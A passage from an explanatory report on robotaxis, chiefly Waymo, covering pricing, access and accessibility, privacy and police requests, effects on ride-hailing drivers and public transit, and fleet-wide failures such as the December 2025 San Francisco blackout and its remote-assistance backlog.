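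In the first example, an operator that knew the most each rider would pay could charge exactly that. It would sell 70 rides, as many as under competition, and keep the whole $490 that riders would otherwise have gained. Real personal pricing is cruder and doesn't hurt everyone. In a 2017 experiment that Consumer Reports cites, two University of Chicago professors estimated that personal prices could raise a company's profit by 55% while lowering the price for more than 60% of its customers. In a robotaxi fleet, the customers who pay more would probably be people without cars who take the same ride to work every day, and the operator can identify them from its own records.

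A subscription can collect some of the same money more openly, by charging frequent riders a flat fee. Waymo began offering one at $30 a month in June 2026, and Miller (2026), in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*, thought it gave riders little in return. It might still benefit Waymo, since riders who have paid the fee have less reason to check Uber.

### Who can get a ride

Robotaxi operators choose where their cars run, and people outside that area get no service. Human ride-hailing drivers go almost anywhere. In a 2018 dissertation on Los Angeles County, Anne Brown found that Lyft trips reached neighborhoods that housed 99.8% of the population. Waymo's service area there is about 120 square miles by Bloomberg's estimate, or roughly 3% of the county's land, although much of the rest is mountain and desert.

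A neighborhood inside a fleet's operating area may still get poor service. Waymo's trip data could show whether its riders wait longer in poorer or mostly Black and Latino areas, but its public California filings don't break trips down by neighborhood. The nearest substitute is the Manhattan simulation by Kügler and colleagues, in which a profit-maximizing operator neglected the zones with low demand.

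A folding wheelchair fits in the trunk of a Waymo Jaguar, but the rider has to get into the seat and stow the chair without a driver's help. Someone who stays in the wheelchair can't use the car. In several cities, Waymo's app instead offers an accessible van with a human driver from a partner company. Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, has sliding doors, a flat floor, braille labels and screen-reader support, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. These features help blind riders and people who find a low car seat difficult, but a person in a powered wheelchair also needs a ramp and some way to secure the chair.

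A single design decision can determine whether wheelchair users can ride in an entire fleet. In 2023 Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that was once Waymo's main rival, showed a wheelchair-accessible version of its Origin shuttle. General Motors dropped the Origin, including the accessible version, in 2024. US federal disability rules don't require taxi companies to buy accessible sedans, but they generally require vans to be accessible unless the company provides equivalent service in another way.

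Riders also need a smartphone and a way to pay in the app, while taxi passengers can hail a ride on the street and pay cash. About one in ten American adults has no smartphone, and the share is closer to one in four among people over 65. A 2023 Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation survey found that 4.2% of American households, and 10.6% of Black households, had no bank account. Many of these people depend on buses or lifts from relatives and would probably use a cheap robotaxi if they could book one.

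Waymo says its service widens access, and for some people it does. Its teen accounts let minors ride without a parent. Waymo (2026) reports that among summer interns in a program it ran with the Boys & Girls Clubs of the Valley, the share who felt stress about commuting fell from 86% to 43% once they had Waymo rides. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and almost any reliable free ride might have had a similar effect.

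### Closing a district or barring a rider

An operator closes a district by editing the map its dispatcher uses. The app then blocks pick-ups and drop-offs there, and the cars already inside leave.

On June 8, 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people set fire to five Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles, and the company withdrew from the area. Before nationwide protests the following weekend, Waymo suspended service in all of Los Angeles and limited it in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Donnelly, who writes a blog on cities and real estate, attributes the sharp dip in Waymo's rides that month to the suspension.

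The decision was sensible for the company, since burning car batteries are dangerous and a crowd could attack a car with a passenger inside. But it also cut off people miles from any protest. Uber and Lyft paused service in some cities under curfew in 2020, but in June 2025 their drivers could still choose where to work. The effect on Los Angeles was small because Waymo was small. By Donnelly's figures, Uber and Lyft give 300 to 320 million rides a year in California, and even Waymo's record quarter in 2026 was only about 5% of that rate. If one operator provided most rides, a decision like this would strand people who needed to get to a hospital or a night shift, and a government that wanted to keep people away from a protest would need to ask only one company.

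An operator can bar a rider simply by closing an account. Operators have good reason to do this when, for example, a passenger smashes a screen or tries to grab the steering wheel. Mistakes are also likely, because a stolen card or a false complaint can look much like real misconduct in the records. Someone Uber bans today can use Lyft or call a taxi. In a city with one operator, a ban would work like the loss of a driving license, except that a customer service department would make the decision instead of a court.

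### What the cars record

A robotaxi company records each rider's name, phone number and payment details, along with the pick-up and drop-off points and times of each trip. Ride-hailing companies hold the same data, so the main difference is the cameras. A Waymo Jaguar has 29 cameras outside, and the newer system has 13, so the 1,200 or so cars around San Francisco carry more than 15,000 between them. They film parked cars, front doors and pedestrians who never agreed to Waymo's terms. Other cameras film the passengers. Waymo says its microphones are on only while a rider is talking to support staff.

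Trip records can identify people even without names attached. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that, in the phone records of 1.5 million people, four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. In 2014 New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips with the license numbers disguised. Outsiders recovered the numbers within days, and one of them matched trips to photographs of celebrities getting into cabs.

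Companies have themselves misused passengers' trip records. In 2012 Uber published a blog post that used its riders' late-night trips to estimate where people were having one-night stands. Two years later, journalists reported that Uber employees could watch individual customers move around on a map, using an internal tool called God View. Uber later agreed to privacy controls in a settlement with federal regulators.

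Companies can also change their plans for this data. In 2025 a researcher found an unreleased page in Waymo's app that described using video from inside the cars, tied to riders' identities, to train generative AI. Waymo said the page was an unfinished draft and that it did not plan to use the footage for advertising.

### Police requests

Police have used video from driverless cars in their investigations. In 2022 the news site Motherboard published a San Francisco police training document that said the cars recorded constantly and could provide leads, and that investigators had already used their footage several times. In 2023 Bloomberg found nine search warrants for video from Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco and in the Arizona county that includes Phoenix. In April 2025 the Los Angeles police released a Waymo car's video of a hit-and-run while they looked for the driver.

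Nine warrants is a small number, but the two companies then had only a few hundred cars on the road, and courts keep many warrants sealed. The current rate is unknown. Waymo says it requires a warrant, subpoena or similar legal demand and tries to narrow requests that are too broad. Twice a year, Google publishes a count of government requests for its users' data. Robotaxi operators have generally published nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot check how often Waymo narrows or refuses a request.

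A request for video from every car that passed a corner in a given hour covers everyone who was there, while a request for a rider's trips covers only that rider. As the fleet grows, fewer places and times will go unrecorded. Partly for this reason, some protesters in Los Angeles regarded the cars as targets.

### What passengers gain without a driver

Operators have a strong argument that self-driving fleets reduce discrimination, because a dispatcher does not look at the person booking. In a 2016 experiment of nearly 1,500 trips in Boston and Seattle, UberX drivers in Boston canceled on riders with African American-sounding names more than twice as often as on riders with white-sounding names. Brown's Los Angeles study found that taxis were worse, with Black riders waiting 6 to 15 minutes longer than white riders. In September 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its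 drivers routinely refuse people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs. A robotaxi has no driver to cancel on a rider or refuse a guide dog. Software can still treat people differently if fares and waiting times vary by neighborhood, as the Chicago study suggests they do for Uber and Lyft.

The second argument is safety. Uber disclosed 2,717 reports of the most serious kinds of sexual assault on its American trips in 2021 and 2022. Passengers commit some of these assaults, but robotaxis eliminate those that drivers commit against riders. The cameras also help catch people who damage the cars. In 2024 San Francisco prosecutors charged a woman with slashing the tires of 17 Waymos, based partly on video from the cars.

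But a driver can also protect a passenger. In September 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and harassed the woman inside, asking for her phone number. A human driver might have reversed or steered around them. The car is built not to drive at people, so it waited in the road until they left.

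## Effects on drivers' jobs and public transport

California, where Waymo gives most of its rides, has more than 800,000 active ride-hailing drivers, according to KALW's *California rideshare drivers form a union* (2026). New York City, where robotaxis do not yet carry paying passengers, licenses 180,000 taxi and for-hire drivers, according to Vital City. Uber and Lyft don't regularly publish driver numbers for individual cities, so outsiders have no good count for San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix.

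Most of these people drive only a little. By Donnelly's figures, Uber and Lyft give 300 to 320 million rides a year in California, about 390 per driver, or roughly one a day. Gridwise puts average gross pay nationwide in spring 2026 at $15.78 a trip and $24.41 a working hour, so a driver completes about one and a half trips an hour. At that pace, ride-hailing in California amounts to around 100,000 full-time jobs. Waymo's half a million weekly rides across the country would occupy about 8,000 full-time drivers. It has displaced less work than that, because some of its riders would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed home.

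### What drivers have earned since robotaxis arrived

Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025) compares median earnings in July 2024 and July 2025. The last column below is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing the change in monthly pay by the change in hourly pay:

| | Pay per trip | Trips per hour | Pay per hour | Pay per month | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
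| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | −5.3% | −7.0% | −2% |
| Los Angeles | +0.4% | −9.9% | −4.7% | −18.4% | −14% |
| Phoenix | −2.4% | +0.9% | −3.8% | −9.0% | −5% |
| San Francisco | −3.1% | −5.1% | −6.9% | +7.8% | +16% |
| Nationwide | +3.4% | −2.7% | +1.0% | +8.0% | +7% |

Drivers' hourly pay fell in all four robotaxi cities while it rose slightly nationwide. If robotaxis were taking riders away, drivers should first notice fewer trips per hour, but that happened only in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Drivers in Austin and Phoenix were slightly busier but earned less per trip, which looks more like a change in what the companies paid or in the kind of trips people took. Waymo had also been open to the public in Phoenix for almost five years by then.

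San Francisco drivers made up for lower hourly pay by working more. Los Angeles drivers worked less, and it's unclear from the figures whether they chose to or gave up because riders were scarce. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports from newer Gridwise data that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

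Driver pay was also falling in places with few robotaxis or none. The Rideshare Guy cites data from another earnings app, Solo, in which inflation-adjusted pay fell over a year in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas. Pay fell by nearly 8% in Denver, the largest drop, and by nearly 4% in Houston, but rose by about 1% in Atlanta, where Waymo was operating. Gridwise Analytics (2026) found that trips per hour fell by 5.32% in five robotaxi cities and by 2.56% nationwide. The nationwide fall must have another cause, probably more drivers or weaker demand. Robotaxis, along with anything else peculiar to those five cities, would therefore explain less than three percentage points of the fall there.

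The number of drivers competing for fares can have a large effect on their incomes. China had about 4.4 million licensed ride-hailing drivers in 2022 and about 7 million two years later. Taxi drivers in Wuhan blamed Apollo Go for their lost income in 2024, although it had only around 1% of the city's cars for hire.

Some Austin drivers told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped 30% to 40% since Waymo arrived. Molla's *Uber says it's doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo had only a little over 100 cars there in September 2025. At two dozen rides a day each, those cars would have replaced the daily work of about 200 full-time drivers. That loss of work could hurt someone who drove mainly downtown, but it is too small to cut most drivers' income by a third.

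The newest figures look better for drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares spring 2024 with spring 2026 and finds that San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across five robotaxi cities, the typical fee that Uber and Lyft kept from each trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25, while it rose by 19% nationwide. Drivers' bonuses in those cities rose from 50 cents to $1.43 a trip, more than making up for a 23-cent fall in other incentives. Uber and Lyft may so far be absorbing much of the effect of competition themselves to keep riders and drivers, but they have no obligation to continue. The 16% increase could also partly reflect longer hours, as higher earnings seem to have done in 2025, and Gridwise says its comparison can't isolate the effect of robotaxis.

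### Robotaxis for steady demand, people for the peaks

Uber wants robotaxis to serve the demand that is always there and human drivers to serve the rest. Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026) reports that in the part of Austin where robotaxis run, a typical Monday has about 45% as many trips as a Saturday, and the quietest hours have about 5% as many as the weekly peak.

The case for mixing robotaxis and human drivers is that idle cars are expensive. The $100,000 robotaxi in the earlier example recovers its price at $2.74 a ride if it gives 20 rides every day. If it worked only on Saturdays, it would need $19.23 a ride. A human driver gets $15.78 for an average trip and also provides the car and pays for the fuel, so calling in people on Saturdays is cheaper. If the car's price were $50,000, however, the Saturday robotaxi would need only $9.62 a ride, plus charging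 and cleaning, and the operator might well buy it.

Uber estimates that robotaxis on its app in Austin and Atlanta give about 30% more trips a day than those in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where the operators mostly use their own apps. Uber has an interest in this result, and the estimate compares different cities. But Waymo's customers do seem to wait longer at busy times, and Uber puts average waits for a robotaxi in San Francisco at least 25% above its own. Human drivers can therefore end up serving peak demand even where no company has planned a mixed fleet.

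For a full-time driver, this can mean higher hourly pay but a much smaller income. Suppose a driver earns $30 an hour for 12 busy hours a week and $20 an hour for 28 quieter ones, or $920 in total. If robotaxis take the quiet hours, the driver earns $360 a week. Average hourly pay rises 30%, but weekly income falls 61%. The car loan and insurance stay the same, and these costs are large. One Phoenix driver in The Rideshare Guy's roundup took in $65,000 in a year and kept about $40,000. The change would suit people who drive on Saturday nights on top of another job, unless full-time drivers all move to the same hours.

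This may be why Uber and its drivers describe the same cities differently. Uber says that the number of human drivers and their average hourly earnings both rose in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) notes that the union has anecdotes and screenshots but no combined data, and that higher gas and insurance costs could also have contributed.

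Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has since said that the company is recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, partly to protect the earnings of those already there. That would keep average earnings up, but the people who were never recruited would lose out, and a survey of current drivers would miss them. People may also give up on a trade before it is automated. Salman (2025) found that truck-driving employment and new commercial licenses fell more in American areas more exposed to driverless vehicles, while the remaining drivers worked longer hours.

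Uber expects robotaxis to spread through dense city centers over the next five to ten years while human drivers fill gaps and serve the suburbs, according to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026).

### The jobs a driverless fleet creates

Besides driving, a driver cleans the car, helps with luggage, reports damage and deals with accidents. Research at George Washington University found that removing the driver splits this work among remote staff, customer support, maintenance crews and people who handle incidents (described in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment*, 2025).

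Operators don't publish how many people do these jobs, but a rough estimate is possible for Waymo. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. Covering those 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars now needs two hours of cleaning, charging and repair a day, which is a guess, the depots need another 1,400 workers. The total of about 1,700 is roughly one job for every five full-time drivers that the same rides would need.

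Some of the new jobs are also far from the old ones. Depot staff have to work near the riders, but Waymo said about half its remote assistance staff were in the Philippines, and a driver who loses fares in San Francisco can't easily take one of those jobs.

Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars at depots (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). The work can be unpleasant. One depot worker told Reist (2026, *Cleaning Up Poop*) that human feces was not the worst thing they had found on a back seat. Depot work also usually has fixed shifts, while many people chose ride-hailing because they could decide when to work.

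Self-driving fleets also create occasional gig work. If a passenger leaves a Waymo's door open, the car can't drive off until someone shuts it. Fortune (2026) reports that a DoorDash courier in Atlanta was offered a total of $11.25 to close one, and that drivers on a towing app in Los Angeles have received up to $24. Better doors will presumably end this work. Fortune (2026) also reports that Waymo is paying for technicians' scholarships and has helped set up an automotive course at Bronx Community College.

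### What drivers' organizations have won

Drivers' largest gains in 2025 and 2026 were rights to bargain with Uber and Lyft. A 2025 California law lets ride-hailing drivers unionize without becoming employees if 30% of active drivers sign up. The California Gig Workers Union exceeded that threshold in August 2026 with more than 200,000 signatures. The state labor board certified it on September 9, and its organizers planned to survey drivers before negotiating a first contract (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*). Massachusetts certified its first ride-hailing union in May, and Illinois has passed a similar law, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026).

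These unions bargain with the companies that still use drivers. A contract can secure higher pay from Uber, but it does not bind Waymo, and higher pay makes robotaxis cheaper by comparison. Drivers therefore also need help from governments. The Atlanta union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining and grants, a ban on robotaxi pick-ups at the airport, and limits on the number of cars. Waymo has a little over 200 cars in the city, each giving perhaps 20 rides a day, so the fee would raise roughly $700,000 to $1.5 million a year. Some of these measures need state action, and Georgia's law broadly permits driverless cars.

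In New York, drivers and fleet owners have so far kept robotaxis out. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. For-hire vehicle groups immediately attacked the plan in the Black Car Fund's *For-Hire Vehicle Industry, Drivers Warn Gov. Hochul Proposal to Welcome Driverless Cars* (2026), and she dropped it in February. Waymo had reportedly offered $20 million for displaced drivers in exchange for access to the state. Vital City calculated that this would amount to a one-time payment of $111 for each of the city's 180,000 licensed drivers.

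### How a transit system can lose riders twice

Unlike ride-hailing, public transport is vulnerable to what planners call the transit death spiral. When a bus route loses passengers, the agency loses fares. If it then runs fewer buses, the remaining passengers wait longer and some of them leave too.

How far ridership falls depends mostly on who pays for the service. Past service changes suggest that a 10% cut in service loses about 5% of riders. Suppose robotaxis take 10% of an agency's riders, and fares cover a quarter of its costs. The agency loses 2.5% of its budget and cuts service by the same percentage, which drives away another 1.25% of riders. Each further round of cuts is much smaller, and the total loss settles at about 11.4% of riders. If fares cover two thirds of costs, as they roughly did before the pandemic at BART, the Bay Area's regional rail system, the loss reaches 15%.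 If politicians cut the subsidy in step with ridership, it reaches 20%.

With these numbers, the spiral always stops. A steady subsidy protects the service. The larger danger may therefore be political, because voters who ride robotaxis have less reason to pay for buses.

### What ride-hailing did to transit

There are still too few robotaxis to have a clear effect on transit ridership. In a 2026 survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, 5% of Los Angeles County residents said they had used a robotaxi in the past year, against 28% for ordinary ride-hailing. Waymo's cars around San Francisco give at most about 29,000 rides a day, while Muni, the city's bus and light-rail system, carries about half a million passengers on a weekday. If a fifth of those robotaxi riders would otherwise have taken Muni, roughly the share of Henao's Denver passengers who said they would have used transit, Muni would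 lose about 1% of its passengers. With 6,000 robotaxis, it would lose about 6%.

Studies of Uber and Lyft, which have a longer record, disagree about their effect on public transport ridership. Jonathan Hall, Craig Palsson and Joseph Price found in 2018 that Uber's arrival raised ridership at the average American transit agency by 5% after two years. A 2019 study by Michael Graehler and colleagues found that bus ridership fell by 1.7% and rail ridership by 1.3% for each year that ride-hailing had been in a city. Ward and colleagues found no significant effect on average, but larger losses in areas with higher incomes and more childless households.

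Gregory Erhardt and colleagues estimated that ride-hailing cut San Francisco's bus ridership by about 10% between 2010 and 2015. Many of the passengers most willing to leave the bus for a car have therefore already left, and robotaxis would take them from Uber. A much cheaper robotaxi could still attract people who can't afford to use Uber every day.

### Stations, night rides and thin routes

Robotaxis can also bring passengers to transit. Waymo said in 2024 that 36% of its San Francisco riders had used its cars to connect with services such as BART or Muni. That figure may include people who did so only once, so it is a poor guide to how many rides end at a station. An earlier survey at the University of California, Davis, found that ride-hailing users rode buses 6% less and commuter trains 3% more, which would make sense if people use cars to replace slow bus trips and to reach fast trains.

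Cities would save the most by replacing buses with robotaxis on routes where the buses run nearly empty. A bus that costs $150 an hour to run costs $5 per trip if it carries 30 people in that hour, and $30 per trip if it carries five. At Waymo's average San Francisco fare of $19.69, paying for robotaxi rides would be cheaper than running that bus on any route with fewer than about eight passengers an hour.

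The few contracts so far are small. In 2025 Waymo and Via, a company that runs on-demand public transport, announced that Waymo's cars would join Chandler Flex, a city service in the Phoenix suburbs. The Phoenix region's transit agency had earlier tried Waymo's cars in its program of subsidized rides for older and disabled people. Late-night service has mostly used human drivers. In 2016 Pinellas County, Florida, began giving low-income workers free Uber rides for shifts that start or end after the buses stop.

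Paratransit, the door-to-door service that US law requires for people whose disabilities keep them off ordinary buses, looks like the best candidate for self-driving fleets because a single trip can cost an agency $80 or more. Boston's agency found that subsidized Uber and Lyft rides cost far less per trip, but customers then took more trips, which used up much of the saving. Many paratransit passengers need a driver's help to get from their door to the car.

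In 2017 Innisfil, a town of about 37,000 people in Ontario, Canada, subsidized Uber rides instead of starting a bus service, after estimating that one bus would cost C$270,000 a year. Residents used the service so much that by 2019 the town was budgeting about C$900,000 for it. The town raised fares and limited how many trips each person could take. When a city pays by the ride, its costs rise with every new passenger, whereas a bus costs about the same whether it is empty or full.

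### If a city gives up its buses and trains

In simulations, robotaxis tend to work better on quiet routes and transit on busy ones. Yu Shen, Hongmou Zhang and Jinhua Zhao (2018) simulated trips to and from a train station in Singapore. Keeping the busy bus routes and replacing the quiet ones with shared driverless cars improved service and used less road space. Rounaq Basu and colleagues (2018) replaced all mass transit in a simulated city with a driverless fleet. They concluded that the fleet could not replace transit without heavy congestion. Car travel in the Lisbon simulation also rose much more without the metro than with it.

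The difference in capacity between trains and robotaxis is largest where many people cross the same narrow place. Before the pandemic, BART carried about 28,000 people an hour under San Francisco Bay at the busiest times, roughly twice as many as the Bay Bridge carried. At 1.4 passengers a car, moving those train passengers would take 20,000 robotaxis an hour on a bridge that was already full.

A city that closed its bus routes would also lose its main protection against high fares, since a monopoly fleet operator can charge more when riders have fewer alternatives. The city could not quickly rebuild the service, because it would have to order buses, reopen depots and hire drivers while the operator kept charging the higher price.

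An operator can also leave out places that a public agency has to serve. Uber, which competes with Waymo, complains of "AV deserts" in Oakland and other less affluent parts of the East Bay, where robotaxi companies offer no service. An American transit agency has to study the effect on minority passengers and hear from the public before it makes a major service cut, but a robotaxi company generally does not. The federal duty to provide paratransit applies only near bus and rail lines and during their operating hours, so when a city closes a bus route, disabled people along it can lose their legal right to paratransit as well.

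## When a whole fleet stops at once

A city that has closed its bus routes needs its robotaxis to work every day. Human drivers have flat tires and breakdowns at different times, so a city rarely loses many of them together, but robotaxis in one fleet can all stop at once for the same reason.

If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of stalling on any given day, an average of ten cars stall per day. If the stalls are unrelated, the daily number almost never exceeds 25, so a few tow trucks can deal with them. If a single shared fault causes every stall, no cars stall on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 1,000 stop at once, which can block a city.

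### What the cars share

The cars share their driving software, so they also share its faults. In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis, apparently its whole fleet, after 11 cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported an earlier recall, in June, for driving past ramp closures into construction sites. California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways in November because of several incidents, including one in which three of its cars entered the same active construction zone.

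The cars also share a data link, receiving trips, map changes and remote assistance over mobile networks and through the operator's servers. If the servers fail, every car loses contact at once.

The cars in a fleet also share a support desk. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty in February 2026, one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff work as a common pool, answering requests as they come in, usually within seconds, rather than watching particular cars. This lets a few people serve many cars when requests come at random, but it works badly when one event makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

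Finally, the cars follow the same instructions, so if the rule is to stop and ask for help in a certain situation, every car in that situation will do so. One stopped car holds up a street for a minute, but hundreds can jam a district.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross.

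A vehicle does not have to get stuck when its request goes unanswered. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck in that situation would carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in reply to the same inquiry that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. At the dark signals, however, cars that requested confirmation waited until someone replied.

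Most of the detail comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) answered the regulator's questions on January 30, and the city's agencies replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The mayor's text message in the table below comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

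| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th streets; a stalled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
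| 5:43 p.m. | A 911 dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park its cars or bring them in |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of stalled robotaxis to the city reach their peak |

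The worst period for the city came after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending rides does not remove cars from the street, and a car returning to the depot may have to cross more intersections with dark signals and send more queries.

Between 3 and 8 p.m. during the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed during the protests of June 8, 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

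Each step in moving a stalled robotaxi takes a firefighter away from the emergency. Firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the operator's staff through the car's outside speaker. If the staff can't move the car remotely, they may let a firefighter drive it away.

SFMTA counted 42 reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven cases, Waymos blocked city buses or trains, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency considers these figures a serious undercount because its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports. It also concedes that its records make it hard to separate the harm caused by robotaxis from the harm caused by the blackout itself.

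The city would have had a difficult evening even without Waymo. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the Bay Area's regional trains and the city's light rail also cut service, and Waymo blames the dark traffic signals for most of the gridlock. But a stopped robotaxi can block any street, whereas a stopped train usually blocks only its own line.

### How many cars stalled

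In its account of a March 2026 city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled during the December power outage. It seems to have mistaken stops for cars. Waymo had only 1,429 cars in all of California in August 2025, and its filing shows 829 cars in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops, about two each. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages.

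The regulator counts a stoppage when a car stands still for at least two minutes and needs outside help to proceed. Waymo objects that the total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic or waiting behind another stopped vehicle, and that the help may not always have been necessary. Even so, 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo has not released the locations or durations, which the city wants for emergency planning.

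More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA says that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo's spokesman told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that the company's crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that emergency crews moved two cars. But the city's records show emergency crews moving cars in at least four incidents.

From July to September 2026, Waymo's California cars made about 1,760 remote assistance stops a day. If that count uses the same definition as the one for the evening, cars in part of one city made almost as many stops in 11 hours as cars across the whole state did on an average day nine months later.

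### When questions arrive faster than answers

Waits grow long when requests for help arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving where the traffic signals are out, and each sends a request every ten minutes, so 100 requests arrive a minute. If staff can clear 80 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 7.5 minutes for an answer. A quarter more staff would prevent the backlog.

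This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate while hundreds of cars stand still. If a waiting car sends nothing new, the backlog levels off. With 200 cars waiting, the other 800 send 80 requests a minute, which is exactly what the staff can handle. In that version, staff can keep only 800 cars moving however many there are:

| Cars among dark signals | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
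|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 0 | none |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,500 | 800 | 700 | 8.8 minutes |
| 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 cars increases the number of stopped cars sixfold. An operator that adds cars without adding support staff or reducing how often cars need help may therefore see no problem for years, until one event creates more requests than its staff can handle.

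Real queues can be worse, because a waiting car blocks others. If five robotaxis are in line at a dark junction and staff answer the last one first, it can't move, and it may have to ask again when it reaches the front. The cars behind the first may also send their own requests because they can't proceed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He adds that poor sorting of requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone would.

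Nobody outside Waymo has the real numbers for this calculation. According to SFCTA, the company's representatives declined at the March hearing to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, although Waymo had published both figures two weeks earlier. They also would not say how long Waymo's cars had blocked traffic or when its capacity to respond would grow. The published figure of 70 remote staff is a typical worldwide number, so it doesn't show how many were answering San Francisco's cars that evening. Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

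At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood focused on the staff in the Philippines, but their distance from the cars probably mattered little. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach a car from Waymo's American centers and 250 from those abroad, a negligible difference in a wait of several minutes.

### What Waymo changed

Three days after the blackout, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests had created a backlog. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the blackout an "operational management failure".

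Waymo then made two changes to reduce the backlog. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals jump, and the company can mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they ask less often. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that in a regional outage cars would not need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. In the example above, cars that asked half as often would send 50 requests a minute, and the staff could easily keep up.

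The company also said it had given its hotline staff more training, set up a way to prioritize urgent problems, and improved its staffing for large incidents, though it gave no number. It would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages, which dispatchers send to keep driverless cars away from emergencies. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 state law requires operators to have a person answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.

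The timeline casts some doubt on Waymo's account. The company wrote that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals until about 5 p.m., but one of them blocked firefighters at 2:20 and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3. The early calls may have had causes other than dark signals, in which case marking a blackout on the map would not have prevented them.

An earthquake could darken traffic signals, cut mobile service, close roads and start fires on the same afternoon. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, argued that regulators should now demand proof that operators can handle one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would have helped in San Francisco, but they can't help a car that has lost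 its connection.

### The Wuhan stoppage

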